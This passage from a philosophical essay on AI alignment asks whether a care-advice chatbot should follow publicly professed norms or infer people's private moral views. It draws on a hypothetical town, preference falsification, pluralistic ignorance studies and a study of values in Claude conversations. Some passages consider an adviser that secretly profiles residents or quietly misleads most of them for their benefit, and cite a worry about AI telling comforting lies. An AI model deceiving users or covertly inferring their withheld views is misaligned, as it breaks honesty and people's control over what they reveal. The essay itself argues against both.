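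Starke and Jox are more persuasive about responsibility. After doctors withdraw treatment and a patient dies, nobody can check whether she would have agreed, so someone has to answer for the decision and live with it. Starke and Jox fear that surrogates and doctors will be tempted to hand this burden to a machine. A developer could be tempted too. Suppose he built a digital twin of each of the 900 silent residents, let the twins vote on the adviser's outlook, and announced that the town had chosen it. No resident would have made the choice, and the developer would deny having made it himself. A town council might also find it as hard to overrule the twins' vote as a surrogate would find it to overrule a machine's prediction about a patient.

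### A patient who cannot speak and a resident who can

The case for predicting an unconscious patient's choice is that doctors must do something, even if it is only to wait, and she can't tell them what she wants. If she woke up, they would ask her, even if their software were 95 percent accurate. The adviser also has to take some approach to families, but it doesn't need Nora's private opinion to do so. She is awake, so the developer can invite her to contribute and accept that she may decline. Asking 900 people is expensive, and some may lie, but these problems don't make anyone unable to decide.

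The two cases also differ in who bears the consequences. Doctors use a prediction for the patient's benefit, and if it is wrong, she receives the unwanted treatment. The adviser's outlook affects every family that consults it. This weakens Nora's sovereignty in one respect, because she doesn't have the sole control over the town's norms that she has over her body, and she can't veto an outlook merely because it resembles her own. But it also weakens the developer's position. He can't defend the inference as a service to her when he mainly uses it to advise other people, and his mistakes about her may harm a family she has never met.

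Silence also means something different in each case. Few people complete advance directives, and a patient without one may never have got around to it or may have found the subject too upsetting. Her doctors would be wrong to conclude that she wanted them to ignore her values. A resident who withholds her opinion on a question that everyone around her discusses is more likely to mean something by it. She may want nobody to count her view, a higher-order preference of the kind Mainz describes, or she may want it to count as long as no one traces it to her. The developer can't tell which from her silence alone, so he should not treat it as permission.

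Using a correct prediction therefore disrespects a person when it bypasses a decision that is hers and that she can make, including a decision to say nothing. It can also disrespect her after she has lost that ability, if others ignore what she said about how to decide for her. But using the same prediction may be acceptable once her situation changes. Suppose Nora has a stroke and can no longer communicate, and her family has to choose between a nursing home and her daughter's spare room. Her view of filial duty now bears on her own care. Her husband could tell their daughter about it, but if he had died, a model's inference from her forum posts might be the best evidence left. Using it would reveal something she had kept private, but it might also spare her an arrangement she would not have chosen.

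## Whether respect for silence favors publicly avowed norms

A developer who leaves Nora's private opinion alone still has to decide what the adviser will tell families. He might think that respect for people like her settles the matter, and that the adviser should follow the norms residents openly profess. His reasoning could run as follows:

1. People may decide which of their moral views they profess.
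2. A developer who builds an AI system around views that people have not professed overrides that decision.
3. A developer who builds it around norms that people have avowed overrides nobody's decision.
4. If one alignment target overrides people's decisions and another does not, the one that does not is better.
5. So publicly avowed norms are a better alignment target than inferred private views.

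### Testing the steps

Step 1 holds for Nora, but perhaps not for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Stuart Mill's view that voters have a duty to consider the public interest and should therefore vote publicly. On this view, people who exercise power over others owe them an explanation. Nora hasn't tried to exercise power over other families, so she doesn't owe them an explanation of her opinion.

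Step 2 is too broad, because the developer can correct the adviser's picture of the town without counting Nora's view as a vote.

Step 3 depends on how he treats people who say nothing. Suppose, as before, that 150 of the 300 private dissenters and 60 of the other 600 silent residents decline to answer when asked. Suppose also that the remaining 690 say they accept the duty, including the other 150 private dissenters, who don't believe it. With the 100 open dissenters, 790 people have now professed a view.

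| How the developer treats the 210 refusals | Share of residents who seem to accept the duty |
|---|---|
| As agreement with the professed norm | 90% (900 of 1,000) |
| As missing answers | 87% (690 of 790) |
| As hidden views, which he infers correctly | 75% (750 of 1,000) |

The true share is 60 percent. A developer who treats refusals as agreement is inferring people's views after all, and he is wrong about 150 of the 210 people who refused. He attributes to Nora a view she neither holds nor professes, which is worse than attributing her real one. If he treats refusals as missing answers, he attributes nothing to her and respects her decision not to profess a view. But the adviser will still remind her of what families owe each other, just as it would if she agreed.

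Step 4 leaves out everything else that matters about an alignment target, such as whether the norm is cruel, so it is plausible only when two targets are otherwise equally good.

### What silence does not authorize

Even if every step were sound, the conclusion would only compare two targets, which would not give the developer permission to apply the professed norm to Nora. When club members abstain from a vote, the result still binds them because they joined under rules that say so, even though nobody thinks they voted yes. The town has no such rules for its adviser. Nora's silence gives the developer a reason not to use her view, but it doesn't authorize her neighbors to decide how the adviser will treat her family.

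The neighbors who profess the duty don't supply that authority either. By speaking openly, they let others attribute the view to them, but the view is about what other people should do. Gabriel warns that a system that automatically counts preferences about other people's conduct may restrict those people's freedom or happiness. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) raises the related worry that the norms in an AI system may give some people illegitimate authority over others.

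Standard training methods don't remove this worry. According to MINT Research's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. They concluded that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of the three makes a system's controversial answers politically legitimate enough or provides enough reason to think they are correct.

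Respect for silence also gives no particular reason to prefer avowed norms. The developer would respect Nora's silence equally well if he copied the adviser's outlook from a nursing code, imported it from the next town, chose it by tossing a coin, or had the adviser take no position on the duty.

A defender of avowed norms might reply that Nora can speak up if she dislikes the result, and that by keeping quiet she gives up her influence. She does, but that doesn't mean she accepts whatever others decide. The reply also undermines step 1. The more weight the developer gives to public statements, the more Nora loses by making none, so a system based on avowed norms may itself pressure people to profess their views.

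### Reasons to prefer norms that people can defend openly

There are better arguments for public norms that don't depend on respect for silence. One is Kant's test of whether a principle is compatible with publicity. In one of his examples, a large state considers annexing a small neighbor whose land divides its territory. The large state can't announce a principle of annexing such neighbors, because small states would then unite against it. Kant took this as a sign that the principle is illegitimate.

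The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two problems with this reasoning. A state that knows nobody will intervene could announce the principle and still succeed. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, although the raid may be just. To deal with the police case, the philosopher David Luban proposes that a principle's defeat by publicity suggests injustice only when people have morally justifiable grounds for the reactions that defeat it.

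Keeping a father at home to protect the inheritance still fails the test with Luban's addition, because he would have good grounds to resist. The developer's policy also seems to fail. If he announced that the adviser secretly infers residents' moral views and changes its advice to match, people would write more guardedly or stop using it, and would have good grounds to do so. But he could describe the same policy as "a health service may learn from the people it serves," which hardly anyone would resist. Kant gives no rule for how generally to word a principle, so a developer can often find wording that passes.

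The test supports avowable norms more than avowed ones, since 690 residents may profess a norm that Kant's ideal public would reject.

In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), Brennan and Pettit argue for actual publicity. They begin with how little a single vote matters. Suppose a voter would be $12,000 better off if one candidate won, and has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election. His expected financial gain from voting for that candidate is then one dollar. A whim, a prejudice or a wish to seem generous can easily outweigh it, and under a secret ballot nothing pushes him to think harder.

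Brennan and Pettit would let friends and associates see how a person votes, for example by having each candidate's supporters use a separate booth. Because people want others to accept them, they would try to vote in a "discursively defensible" way. A vote is defensible in this sense if the voter can argue, from considerations that also matter to his listeners, that anyone in his position should vote the same way. It isn't enough for him to say that a candidate will lower his taxes.

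Brennan and Pettit answer the objection that people would vote to please their friends if votes were public. In a pluralistic society, they argue, most people move in such varied circles that they can't please everyone, so they do best to vote in a way they can defend. Similarly, a resident who openly states a view of filial duty may have to answer questions about it.

This argument works less well in the town, where only one adult in ten openly dissents. One resident's public support for the duty hardly affects the adviser, but it may greatly affect what her neighbors think of her. By Brennan and Pettit's own reasoning, she has a strong incentive to say what makes her look good, and if nearly all her neighbors profess the same thing, she can say it without having to defend it. Brennan and Pettit concede in a footnote that social pressure may be undesirable in closed, homogeneous communities,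 and they also accept secret voting where a society cannot eliminate intimidation.

Their argument also conflicts with step 1. They oppose even optional secret voting because it would let people avoid defending themselves or making a public statement. A developer therefore can't cite them and also claim that people are free to influence public decisions without professing their views. They do give him a reason not to count Nora's hidden opinion, which is that nobody could ask her to justify its influence, but that reason is about protecting the people her opinion would affect, not Nora.

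*Laundering preferences* (Goodin 1995) starts from a problem for utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people. If only the amount of satisfaction counts, feeding a starving person is no different from indulging his sadism. A common response is to give people rights that protect them against such preferences. Goodin thinks we should first see whether we can "launder" preferences by looking at what lies behind them.

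One way to launder moral attitudes is to drop those that nobody could defend publicly. This filter would keep the view of a daughter who says full-time care would ruin her health, and remove that of a son who mainly wants to save on fees. Applying it requires knowing people's reasons, and inferred attitudes often come without them. But the developer has to apply the filter to professed norms too, and these can be just as hard to defend.

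These arguments concern the quality of a norm and whether anyone is accountable for it, while respect for silence concerns who decides what Nora stands for. Suppose that every resident would accept her view after an hour of honest discussion. Neither Kant's test nor Goodin's proposal would count against an adviser that adopted her view, but Nora could still object if the developer took it from her posts. Suppose instead that a man announces at a meeting that daughters exist to serve their fathers. A developer who used his view would not override any decision of his, but would build the adviser on a terrible norm.

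The developer can also adopt a norm that Nora happens to accept but that he got from another source. One of the 100 outspoken residents may already have argued for it, or the developer may find it in a book on ethics. He then has to defend the norm on its merits, regardless of how many people secretly agree with it.

### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

Sidgwick feared that openly permitting lies would make people less reluctant to tell them, but he saw no such danger in permitting celibacy. Although he thought either would be disastrous if everyone practiced it, people's desire to marry doesn't depend on thinking they must.

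Filial care might resemble either case. If residents look after their parents mainly out of affection, frank talk about the limits of the duty will do little harm. If they do it mainly because they believe they have to, Sidgwick would have a reason to keep the exceptions secret, even if Nora is right about them. The developer could not tell which is true from the number of residents who reject the duty.

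Sidgwick also thought that the doctrine that secrecy can make an action right should stay fairly secret, and that it might be desirable for ordinary morality to reject it. Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism." A developer who followed Sidgwick could build the adviser on the professed duty and have it quietly excuse a few exhausted daughters. He would use the avowed norm because it is useful for people to believe it, whether or not it is true. An opponent of publicity can thus favor avowed norms without caring about anyone's silence.

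This would be a poor policy for a public health service. Residents would soon compare their answers, and the service would have to mislead most of them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, consider a similar risk with AI systems trained to produce good outcomes, which might tell a comforting lie when it would help a person more than the truth. They treat honesty as a constraint on what a system may do, so no benefit to the user can justify the lie.

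Sidgwick's argument still has some force against the publicity test. He believed secrecy was necessary because most people were not enlightened utilitarians and would misuse complicated exceptions. If he was right, some sound principles will do badly in a real town debate. A developer who includes only norms that survive such debates may exclude some sound ones.

### AI proposals based on norms and agreement

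Several writers on alignment want AI systems to follow norms or agreements instead of preferences, but they mean different things by "norm". Dönmez and Falenska distinguish values, moral judgments and socially enforced norms. In a town where people lose friends for rejecting a duty, residents enforce a norm that many of them don't accept.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn enforced norms by watching a group. A small model joined a group of models working on difficult exam questions. The group had an arbitrary hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble," and withheld its reasoning from a newcomer that broke it. Newcomers that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the researchers used a frontier model. They did better with an added component for working out norms, but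 they also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one test, the rule required a certain symbol, and a model concluded that the words "side" and "velmish" were compulsory too. The copying continued even when the researchers penalized it.

A care adviser that learned the town's norms in this way could make a more serious mistake. If most of the people who take in a parent are daughters, it might conclude that the duty falls on daughters, although nobody has professed such a rule. Even if it identified the enforced norm perfectly, it would have learned what residents punish, which may differ from what they could defend.

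Gabriel sets a higher standard. He doubts that the preferences people reveal in their behavior have any authority over what AI should do, partly because people adapt their wishes to bad circumstances. For example, a daughter who has never seen anyone refuse to take in a parent may not want the option to refuse. He looks for principles that people with different moral outlooks could each endorse for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. People must also still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice.

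The town's professed norm would probably not qualify. The 690 people who say they accept it include 150 who don't, and the rest may not all mean the same thing by it. Gabriel describes this problem in AI ethics, where a review of 84 documents found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them.

Gabriel also discusses Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Residents who didn't know whether they would be the frail father, the daughter or her husband might well want an adviser that describes every option honestly and doesn't shame anyone. This method fits well with respect for silence because it deliberately leaves out what each person actually believes. But someone has to work out what people would choose, and residents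 may dispute the answer.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. They think developers already do something similar when they ask people to rate whether an answer is helpful or harmless, since those ratings apply a standard for assistants rather than express the raters' own wishes. On their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know a person's values or carry conclusions from one setting to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.

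A care adviser that met this standard could explain fees, waiting lists and the strain of home care without deciding what children owe their parents. It would still have to learn what a particular family wants, but it could ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and favor standards that nobody could reasonably reject rather than simply deferring to what a community professes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up their idea of role-based standards, calls for fair deliberation to justify them and asks how communities can gain "true authorship" of the models that serve them.

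Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using a hypothetical agreement when people can't reach an actual one. Working out what people would agree to can bring their private views back in. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways for an AI system to approximate such agreements. In the most detailed one, virtual bargaining, the system may model each person's interests and values and then simulate a negotiation. Simpler methods fill gaps with reasonable assumptions or apply a general rule.

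One formula they use scores an arrangement by multiplying each person's gain over having no agreement. Suppose the adviser scores two arrangements for Nora and her father, and assumes that she would gain less from living together if she rejects the duty.

| Arrangement | Father's gain | Nora's gain if she accepts the duty | Nora's gain if she rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lives with Nora | 6 | 4 | 1 |
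| He lives in a nursing home and she visits often | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If Nora accepts the duty, living together scores 6 × 4 = 24 and the nursing home scores 3 × 5 = 15. If she rejects it, living together scores 6 and the nursing home still scores 15. A system that uses only the fact that she hasn't professed dissent assigns a one-in-three chance that she rejects the duty. The expected score for living together is 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 24 = 18, so the system recommends it. If the system also runs the 80 percent accurate test on her posts and the test flags her as rejecting the duty, that chance rises to two in three, the expected score falls to 12, and the system recommends the nursing home.

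The simulated agreement therefore depends on a guess about the view Nora withheld. Levine and colleagues subtract the cost of each method, which can include computing, storage and the effort of getting information from people. Analyzing Nora's old posts may well cost less than asking her, so the formula could favor profiling her unless the developer also counts intrusion as a cost.

Another objection to agreement-based methods, raised by Kazeev and Phan, is that people with bad values may agree on bad norms. They want AI to follow people's aspirations, such as the wish for an honest adviser, instead of what people reward in the moment, which is often flattery. This doesn't necessarily favor professed views over hidden ones, because hidden views are not always worse. Nora may have thought carefully about filial duty, while some of her neighbors repeat the accepted view out of habit.

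Under their proposal, AI systems must be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, but can adapt to local values where reasonable people differ. They say a competent adviser should take into account reliance on family in old age, and they think a system should present the range of reasonable views on such questions. It can do this without knowing which residents hold which view.

An adviser can also treat silent people fairly without knowing their opinions. In a 2025 paper (listed on Geoff Keeling's PhilPeople page), Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as "the fair treatment of claims." Nora has claims about her health, her time and her father's care, whatever she thinks children owe their parents. An adviser that considers only the interests of people who state their views wrongs her, even though it respects her silence.

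### How much the reason weighs

Respect for silence is one reason to prefer avowed norms, but it applies only when the alternative is to count views that people have withheld. It could decide the choice if a developer had no third option and the two targets were otherwise equally good. It can't justify telling Nora's family that they have a duty because her neighbors say they do.

In the town, the developer does have a third option. The 100 outspoken residents have already shown that people disagree about the duty, so the adviser can say so without relying on views anyone has kept private. The health service could publish a rule that the adviser compares home care and nursing homes fairly and leaves the moral question to families unless they raise it. Residents who accept the duty could object that this rule makes it look optional, and the service would have to answer them. Nora could defend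 the rule publicly by arguing that a health service shouldn't lecture families, without saying what she thinks children owe their parents.

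## When people stay silent under social pressure

Nora could state her opinion without much trouble but chooses not to. Other residents may have less freedom. Irena also thinks that children have no duty to take in their parents, but she cleans houses for families who believe strongly in the duty, and she expects to lose half her customers if she says so. When the subject comes up, she tells them that of course a daughter should take her mother in. A developer might take Irena at her word because people are entitled to choose what they profess, but her customers have largely made that choice for her.

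An adviser that follows avowed norms could also make Irena's situation worse. It would count her as a supporter of the duty and remind every family of it when they ask about care. Hearing this from an official service gives residents another reason to think nearly everyone agrees, so they become more careful about what they say. The next time the developer checks what people profess, he finds even less dissent.

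### Why people profess views they don't hold

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one held privately. Kuran (1989) used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, CIA analysts concluded that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

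Kuran's model works as follows:

1. Each person has a private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which may be different.
2. Her own voice hardly affects the outcome, so she considers only what speaking will do to her.
3. She gains more in reputation from supporting a side when more people publicly support it.
4. She also suffers a loss of integrity when she misrepresents her view, and this loss is greater the further her public position is from her private one.
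5. She changes sides publicly once she expects the other side to have enough support. This level of support is her threshold.
6. Each person who changes sides adds to that support, which may then reach someone else's threshold.

In a simple version, a resident earns 10 points for professing a view, multiplied by the share of residents who profess it. Professing a view she doesn't hold costs her *c* points. If she privately rejects the duty and expects a share *S* of residents to reject it openly, she will speak up when

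10*S* > 10(1 − *S*) − *c*, or *S* > (10 − *c*) ÷ 20

With 10 percent of the town openly dissenting, she speaks up only if she would lose more than 8 points by lying. If she expected 30 percent to dissent openly, a loss of just over 4 points would be enough.

One person's honesty can therefore have a large effect. Suppose six friends go walking every Sunday, and all of them privately reject the duty to go. Each will say so only after a certain number of the others have.

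| Friend | Number of others who must speak first |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 |
| Ben | 1 |
| Clara | 2 |
| David | 3 |
| Eva | 4 |
| Felix | 5 |

Nobody is willing to speak first, so all six keep praising the duty. Then Ana moves her father into a home and can't bear to pretend any longer, which lowers her threshold to zero. Once she speaks, Ben does too, which is enough for Clara, and so on until Felix joins in. But if Ben had needed two others to speak first, only Ana would have spoken. The six friends hold the same opinions about the duty in both cases, and nobody who listened to them beforehand could have predicted which would happen.

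Kuran notes that a change in private opinion can't start such a chain by itself. A change in what people expect from others can start one, but only if enough people are close to their thresholds. Expectations might change, for example, when someone exposes how common preference falsification is. In one of his examples, everyone joins the opposition once people expect it to have more than 20 percent support. In another, the opposition collapses again however much support people expect it to have.

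He later applied the idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argued that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of an uprising. The model fits Irena better than Nora, since everyone in it publicly supports one side or the other and nobody declines to answer.

### Misjudging what the neighbors think

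When people hide their views, their neighbors may draw the wrong conclusions. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. In the town, 600 of the 1,000 adults really do accept the duty and residents underestimate only the size of the minority, so it is not quite an example. It would be one if 600 rejected the duty and each of them thought that almost everyone else accepted it. Grigoryeva and Robbins (2024), in *Every Forest Has Its Shadow*, explain how pluralistic ignorance can keep an unpopular norm alive, since people who overestimate the norm's support feel pressure to support it too.

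Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied this in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives did. In October 2017 they recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and invited them to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew about half of the others in his group. The men answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had agreed. The best guess won a $20 gift card.

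In private, 87 percent of the men agreed, but on average they guessed that only 63 percent of their group did. The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Next, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

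| Outcome | Men who did not see the true figure | Men who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in employment is not. Sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 percent among men who had not overestimated support, and did not change significantly among those who had. One would expect this pattern if fear of disapproval had been holding some of the men back. In a separate experiment, a survey company told some female job seekers that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home. The share who chose a better-paid job in a shopping mall over the same work from home rose from 18 to about 33 percent.

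The later results for the wives rely on their husbands' reports, and the researchers had lost about a quarter of the men from the study by then. They also checked whether men had exaggerated their support to please the researchers. In a national survey, 82 percent agreed when asked directly, and a method that better concealed individual answers gave an estimate of 80 percent. Another survey found that men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 points, compared with 4 points for men who discussed it very often. Silence may have caused men to underestimate support, but as Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge, men who expect disapproval may also avoid the subject.

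Agreeing that women should be allowed to work is also a fairly weak commitment, because someone can agree and still think that a woman's children will suffer if she works. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* repeated the question with male and female students in Riyadh and largely confirmed that they underestimate support for women's freedom to work, but it found markedly different patterns for questions about effects on the family.

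### Gaps between public and private views in the United States

The *Social Pressure Index* (2024), by the American think tank Populace, compared public and private opinion on 64 sensitive statements, using more than 19,000 completed responses from May and June 2024. Populace estimated public opinion by asking people directly. It estimated private opinion with a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

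When asked directly, 37 percent agreed that "we live in a mostly fair society," but only an estimated 7 percent agreed privately. Similarly, 22 percent said they trusted the government to tell the truth, compared with an estimated 4 percent who privately did. Other gaps were small. For example, 65 percent publicly said that the country was headed in the wrong direction, compared with an estimated 69 percent who privately thought so.

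List experiments are imprecise because they compare the average counts of two groups. With 500 people in each group and counts that typically vary by one statement, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 if all 1,000 people answered a direct question. A 30-point gap is probably real, but a gap of a few points may be chance. People may also read a statement less carefully in a list, so social pressure may not explain the whole difference between the two methods.

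An experiment in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) isolates the effect of an audience more cleanly. California students answered questions on sensitive topics such as illegal immigration and preferred pronouns. Braghieri promised some of them anonymity and hinted to others that fellow students might see their answers and names. In a 2021 version of the paper, which covers one campus, the second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to what students considered acceptable. This modest shift was larger among moderates and conservatives than among liberals.

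People distort their public views to different degrees, so a listener can't fully correct for the distortion and some information is lost. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary for Bocconi University, reports that public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones. A developer trying to infer residents' private views from their public statements would face the same problem.

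### Fear, tact, indecision and shame

People may stay silent out of consideration for others, but the objection to deferring to silence assumes that they are afraid to speak. According to Populace, 61 percent of Americans had kept a belief to themselves in the past year because others might find it offensive. They could include both an employee who fears for her job and a man who doesn't want to hurt a friend. Braghieri's students may likewise have feared their classmates or wanted to be considerate of them.

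Festenstein (2018), in *Self-Censorship for Democrats*, uses the term self-censorship only when a person withholds something we would otherwise expect her to say because someone has power over her, though she keeps some control over the decision. He distinguishes this from tact. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Mr. Knightley reproaches Emma for mocking the talkative Miss Bates, and we would not normally say that he is asking her to censor herself. Festenstein adds that we might see it differently if we worried about Mr. Knightley's authority over Emma. Similarly, a daughter who avoids contradicting her father may be doing so out of kindness, or because she has learned that contradicting him has bad consequences for her.

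People may also stay silent because they are undecided, like Ruth, or because they are ashamed of what they think. These reasons can look the same to an observer, although people may open up to different audiences depending on their reason.

| Reason | Example | Where the person might speak freely |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Irena expects to lose customers | On an anonymous form, or among strangers |
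| Tact | A woman's sister is exhausted from caring for a relative | With almost anyone except her sister |
| Indecision | Ruth doesn't know what she owes her mother | Anywhere, but she has no settled view to report |
| Shame | A son thinks only a selfish person could hold his view | Perhaps nowhere, even anonymously |

Irena is the clearest case of someone silenced by avowed norms. The ashamed son is a harder case, because he may have absorbed the norm against his view, or he may be right that the view is selfish. Silence out of tact needs no remedy, and Ruth needs time to think. Silence out of fear is not always bad either. Festenstein thinks we can tolerate a racist keeping his opinions to himself because he fears for his career, when nothing else would let the people he despises take part in public life as equals.

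Outsiders can often recognize conditions that make people hide their views. In *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants expected that when popularity could sway people, they would vote publicly for one design while privately believing in another. Participants did not expect this when the speakers were anonymous. Researchers can also compare what a group says publicly with what it says anonymously, as Braghieri did.

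Identifying who is holding back is harder. In another part of Braghieri's research, students predicted fairly well how much an audience would change their classmates' answers on average. But most did not realize that political ideology was the biggest factor, and many wrongly expected larger changes from white and male students. Even knowing someone's politics helps only a little. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between conservatism and self-censorship on various research topics, so conservatism accounts for only 4 to 12 percent of the variation in self-censorship among professors.

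A person's reason for staying silent is even harder to establish, and she may not fully know it herself. To tell whether Nora is silent out of fear or tact, the developer would have to compare what she says to her sister, her husband and strangers, which would intrude on her further.

### What a developer may do about the pressure

If the developer somehow knows that Irena is afraid, he can't claim that her professed support for the duty shows what she freely chose to stand for. But that doesn't entitle him to infer her real view and use it, because coercion can make a choice invalid without showing that the person would have made the opposite one. Similarly, if a controlling husband forbids his wife to write to her friends, they shouldn't believe him when he says she prefers not to write, but that doesn't give them permission to read her diary.

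Irena has also made a decision within the limits she faces. She knows her customers and has judged that speaking isn't worth the risk. Festenstein argues that the more control people have over their silence, the more reason we have to tolerate it as an exercise of free speech. A developer who overrides Irena's judgment replaces her estimate of the danger with his own, but she would lose her income if he were wrong.

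A system that finds frightened dissenters to help them could also help someone who wants to punish them. Grigoryeva and Robbins note that authoritarian governments invest heavily in technology that makes concealment harder. Even if the developer means well, its records may later reach a new owner or a new government. Kuran observed that revolutionary governments repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution, partly because their leaders remember how quickly the last regime lost its support. And if the developer used the 80 percent accurate test, the 120 residents it wrongly flagged could suffer for a view they don't hold.

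Publishing a total can relieve the pressure without singling anyone out. In the Saudi study, researchers told men only how many people in their group agreed and never matched the men's names to their answers. In a group of 30, though, a unanimous result would have revealed what each man thought.

In the town, the health service could publish that 40 percent of residents reject the duty. If people then expected 40 percent to say so openly, the simple formula implies that anyone who would lose more than 2 points by lying would speak up. But residents would learn only what their neighbors think, not what they will say, so everyone might still wait for someone else to start. A low total can also discourage people. If only 3 percent rejected the duty, Irena would learn that she was even more alone than she had thought.

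Some of the views people then feel free to express may be ugly. Braghieri cites Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, who found that Donald Trump's rise and 2016 victory made people more willing to show anti-immigration attitudes in public. If a town's residents learned how many of them think care is women's work, they might voice that opinion more often too. The health service would have to decide whether open disagreement about the duty is worth that risk.

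Whatever the service publishes, it can stop the adviser from telling Irena's customers that everyone in town agrees with them, which would add to the pressure. If it wants a total, it could ask people, as the Saudi researchers did, instead of analyzing their private messages.

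## Learning moral views from explicit statements and anonymous answers

A developer can learn about residents' moral views without overriding their choice to keep some views private. He can use only what people say explicitly, ask them in a way that keeps their answers secret, or get their permission before he infers anything. All three methods give residents more control over what they reveal than scanning their posts does, but they give the developer a less complete picture of the town's views.

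### Counting only what people state

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that appear in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments. Claude models then read each conversation and listed the values that Claude and the user had expressed. The researchers did not read the conversations themselves, and they discarded any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations.

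They included values that Claude's choices implied, but to respect users' privacy, they included only the values that users had stated explicitly. In their example, a user is choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion. She says she wants everyone to come and wants the reunion "to strengthen our family bonds." The model should record "family bonds" as one of her values but not "economic inclusivity," although she has alluded to the costs and may well be thinking of relatives who can't afford the resort. They also instructed the model not to count requests for facts, even on subjects that involve values. Under this rule, Nora could ask the adviser about nursing-home fees for a year without it recording a moral view.

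The models found no user values in 54.9 percent of the conversations, and no values from Claude in 1.4 percent. Another part of the study, which classified Claude's reactions to users' values, used a looser rule. Its prompt told the model to consider what the user "expresses or strongly implies," and the model found user values in 64.3 percent of conversations, compared with 45.1 percent under the strict rule. The prompts differed in other ways too, so implied values may not explain the whole difference. But a developer who promises to use only explicit statements has to keep that promise in every prompt that processes people's messages.

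The rule protects residents from being assigned views they never stated. It also makes mistakes easier to challenge, because the developer should be able to point to the sentence he relied on. But the line between stating and implying is not sharp. If a resident writes, "I refuse to feel guilty for having a life of my own," then "personal freedom" stays close to her words, while "rejects filial duty" goes well beyond them. Models seem able to follow the rule fairly well. When six reviewers checked 80 conversations users had submitted as feedback, the user values the model extracted matched the reviewers' judgment 93.8 percent of the time.

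Explicit statements to a chatbot are also made in private. A resident who tells the adviser that she owes her father nothing has permitted it to consider that view when advising her, but she has not clearly permitted the developer to count it when deciding how the adviser will speak to everyone else.

The rule misses most of what the developer wants to know, because people who ask a chatbot for help rarely need to state a moral position. The most common value users stated was authenticity, which appeared in 3.8 percent of conversations, most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or career materials. Efficiency and clarity came next. These are mostly standards for getting a task done, though Huang and colleagues were studying Claude's behavior rather than people's moral beliefs.

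Explicit statements can also be false. If Irena tells the adviser what she tells her customers, it will record that she thinks daughters should take in their mothers. A developer who counts only explicit statements will overestimate support for the duty.

### Voting in secret

A secret ballot lets people influence a decision without telling anyone what they think. Suppose the town's health service sends every resident a ballot paper about filial duty. Irena can reject the duty without losing any customers. The developer can count her view because she has submitted it for that purpose. She also knows the question and has time to think about it. Brennan and Pettit oppose secret voting because her neighbors can't ask her to defend her vote, but she has still decided for herself to let her view count.

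People can answer very differently in secret. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on whether to amend the state constitution to declare that life begins at conception. A telephone poll a day earlier had found that 44 percent of likely voters planned to vote against the amendment, according to Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*. In the secret ballot, 57.6 percent voted against it. Even if the 11 percent who were undecided had all voted no, the total would have reached only 55 percent. The poll showed no similar error for anything else on the ballot, so many people had probably hidden their opposition to this measure.

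The health service could also ask whether the adviser should remind families of a duty to take in their parents, which is a better question than whether children have that duty. Some residents who accept the duty may not want a chatbot to lecture people about it, and the developer could not learn this by inferring their views on the duty itself. Residents could also help decide how a shared service behaves without disclosing, even anonymously, what they think of the duty. Even if a majority wanted the reminders, they might still be unfair to everyone else.

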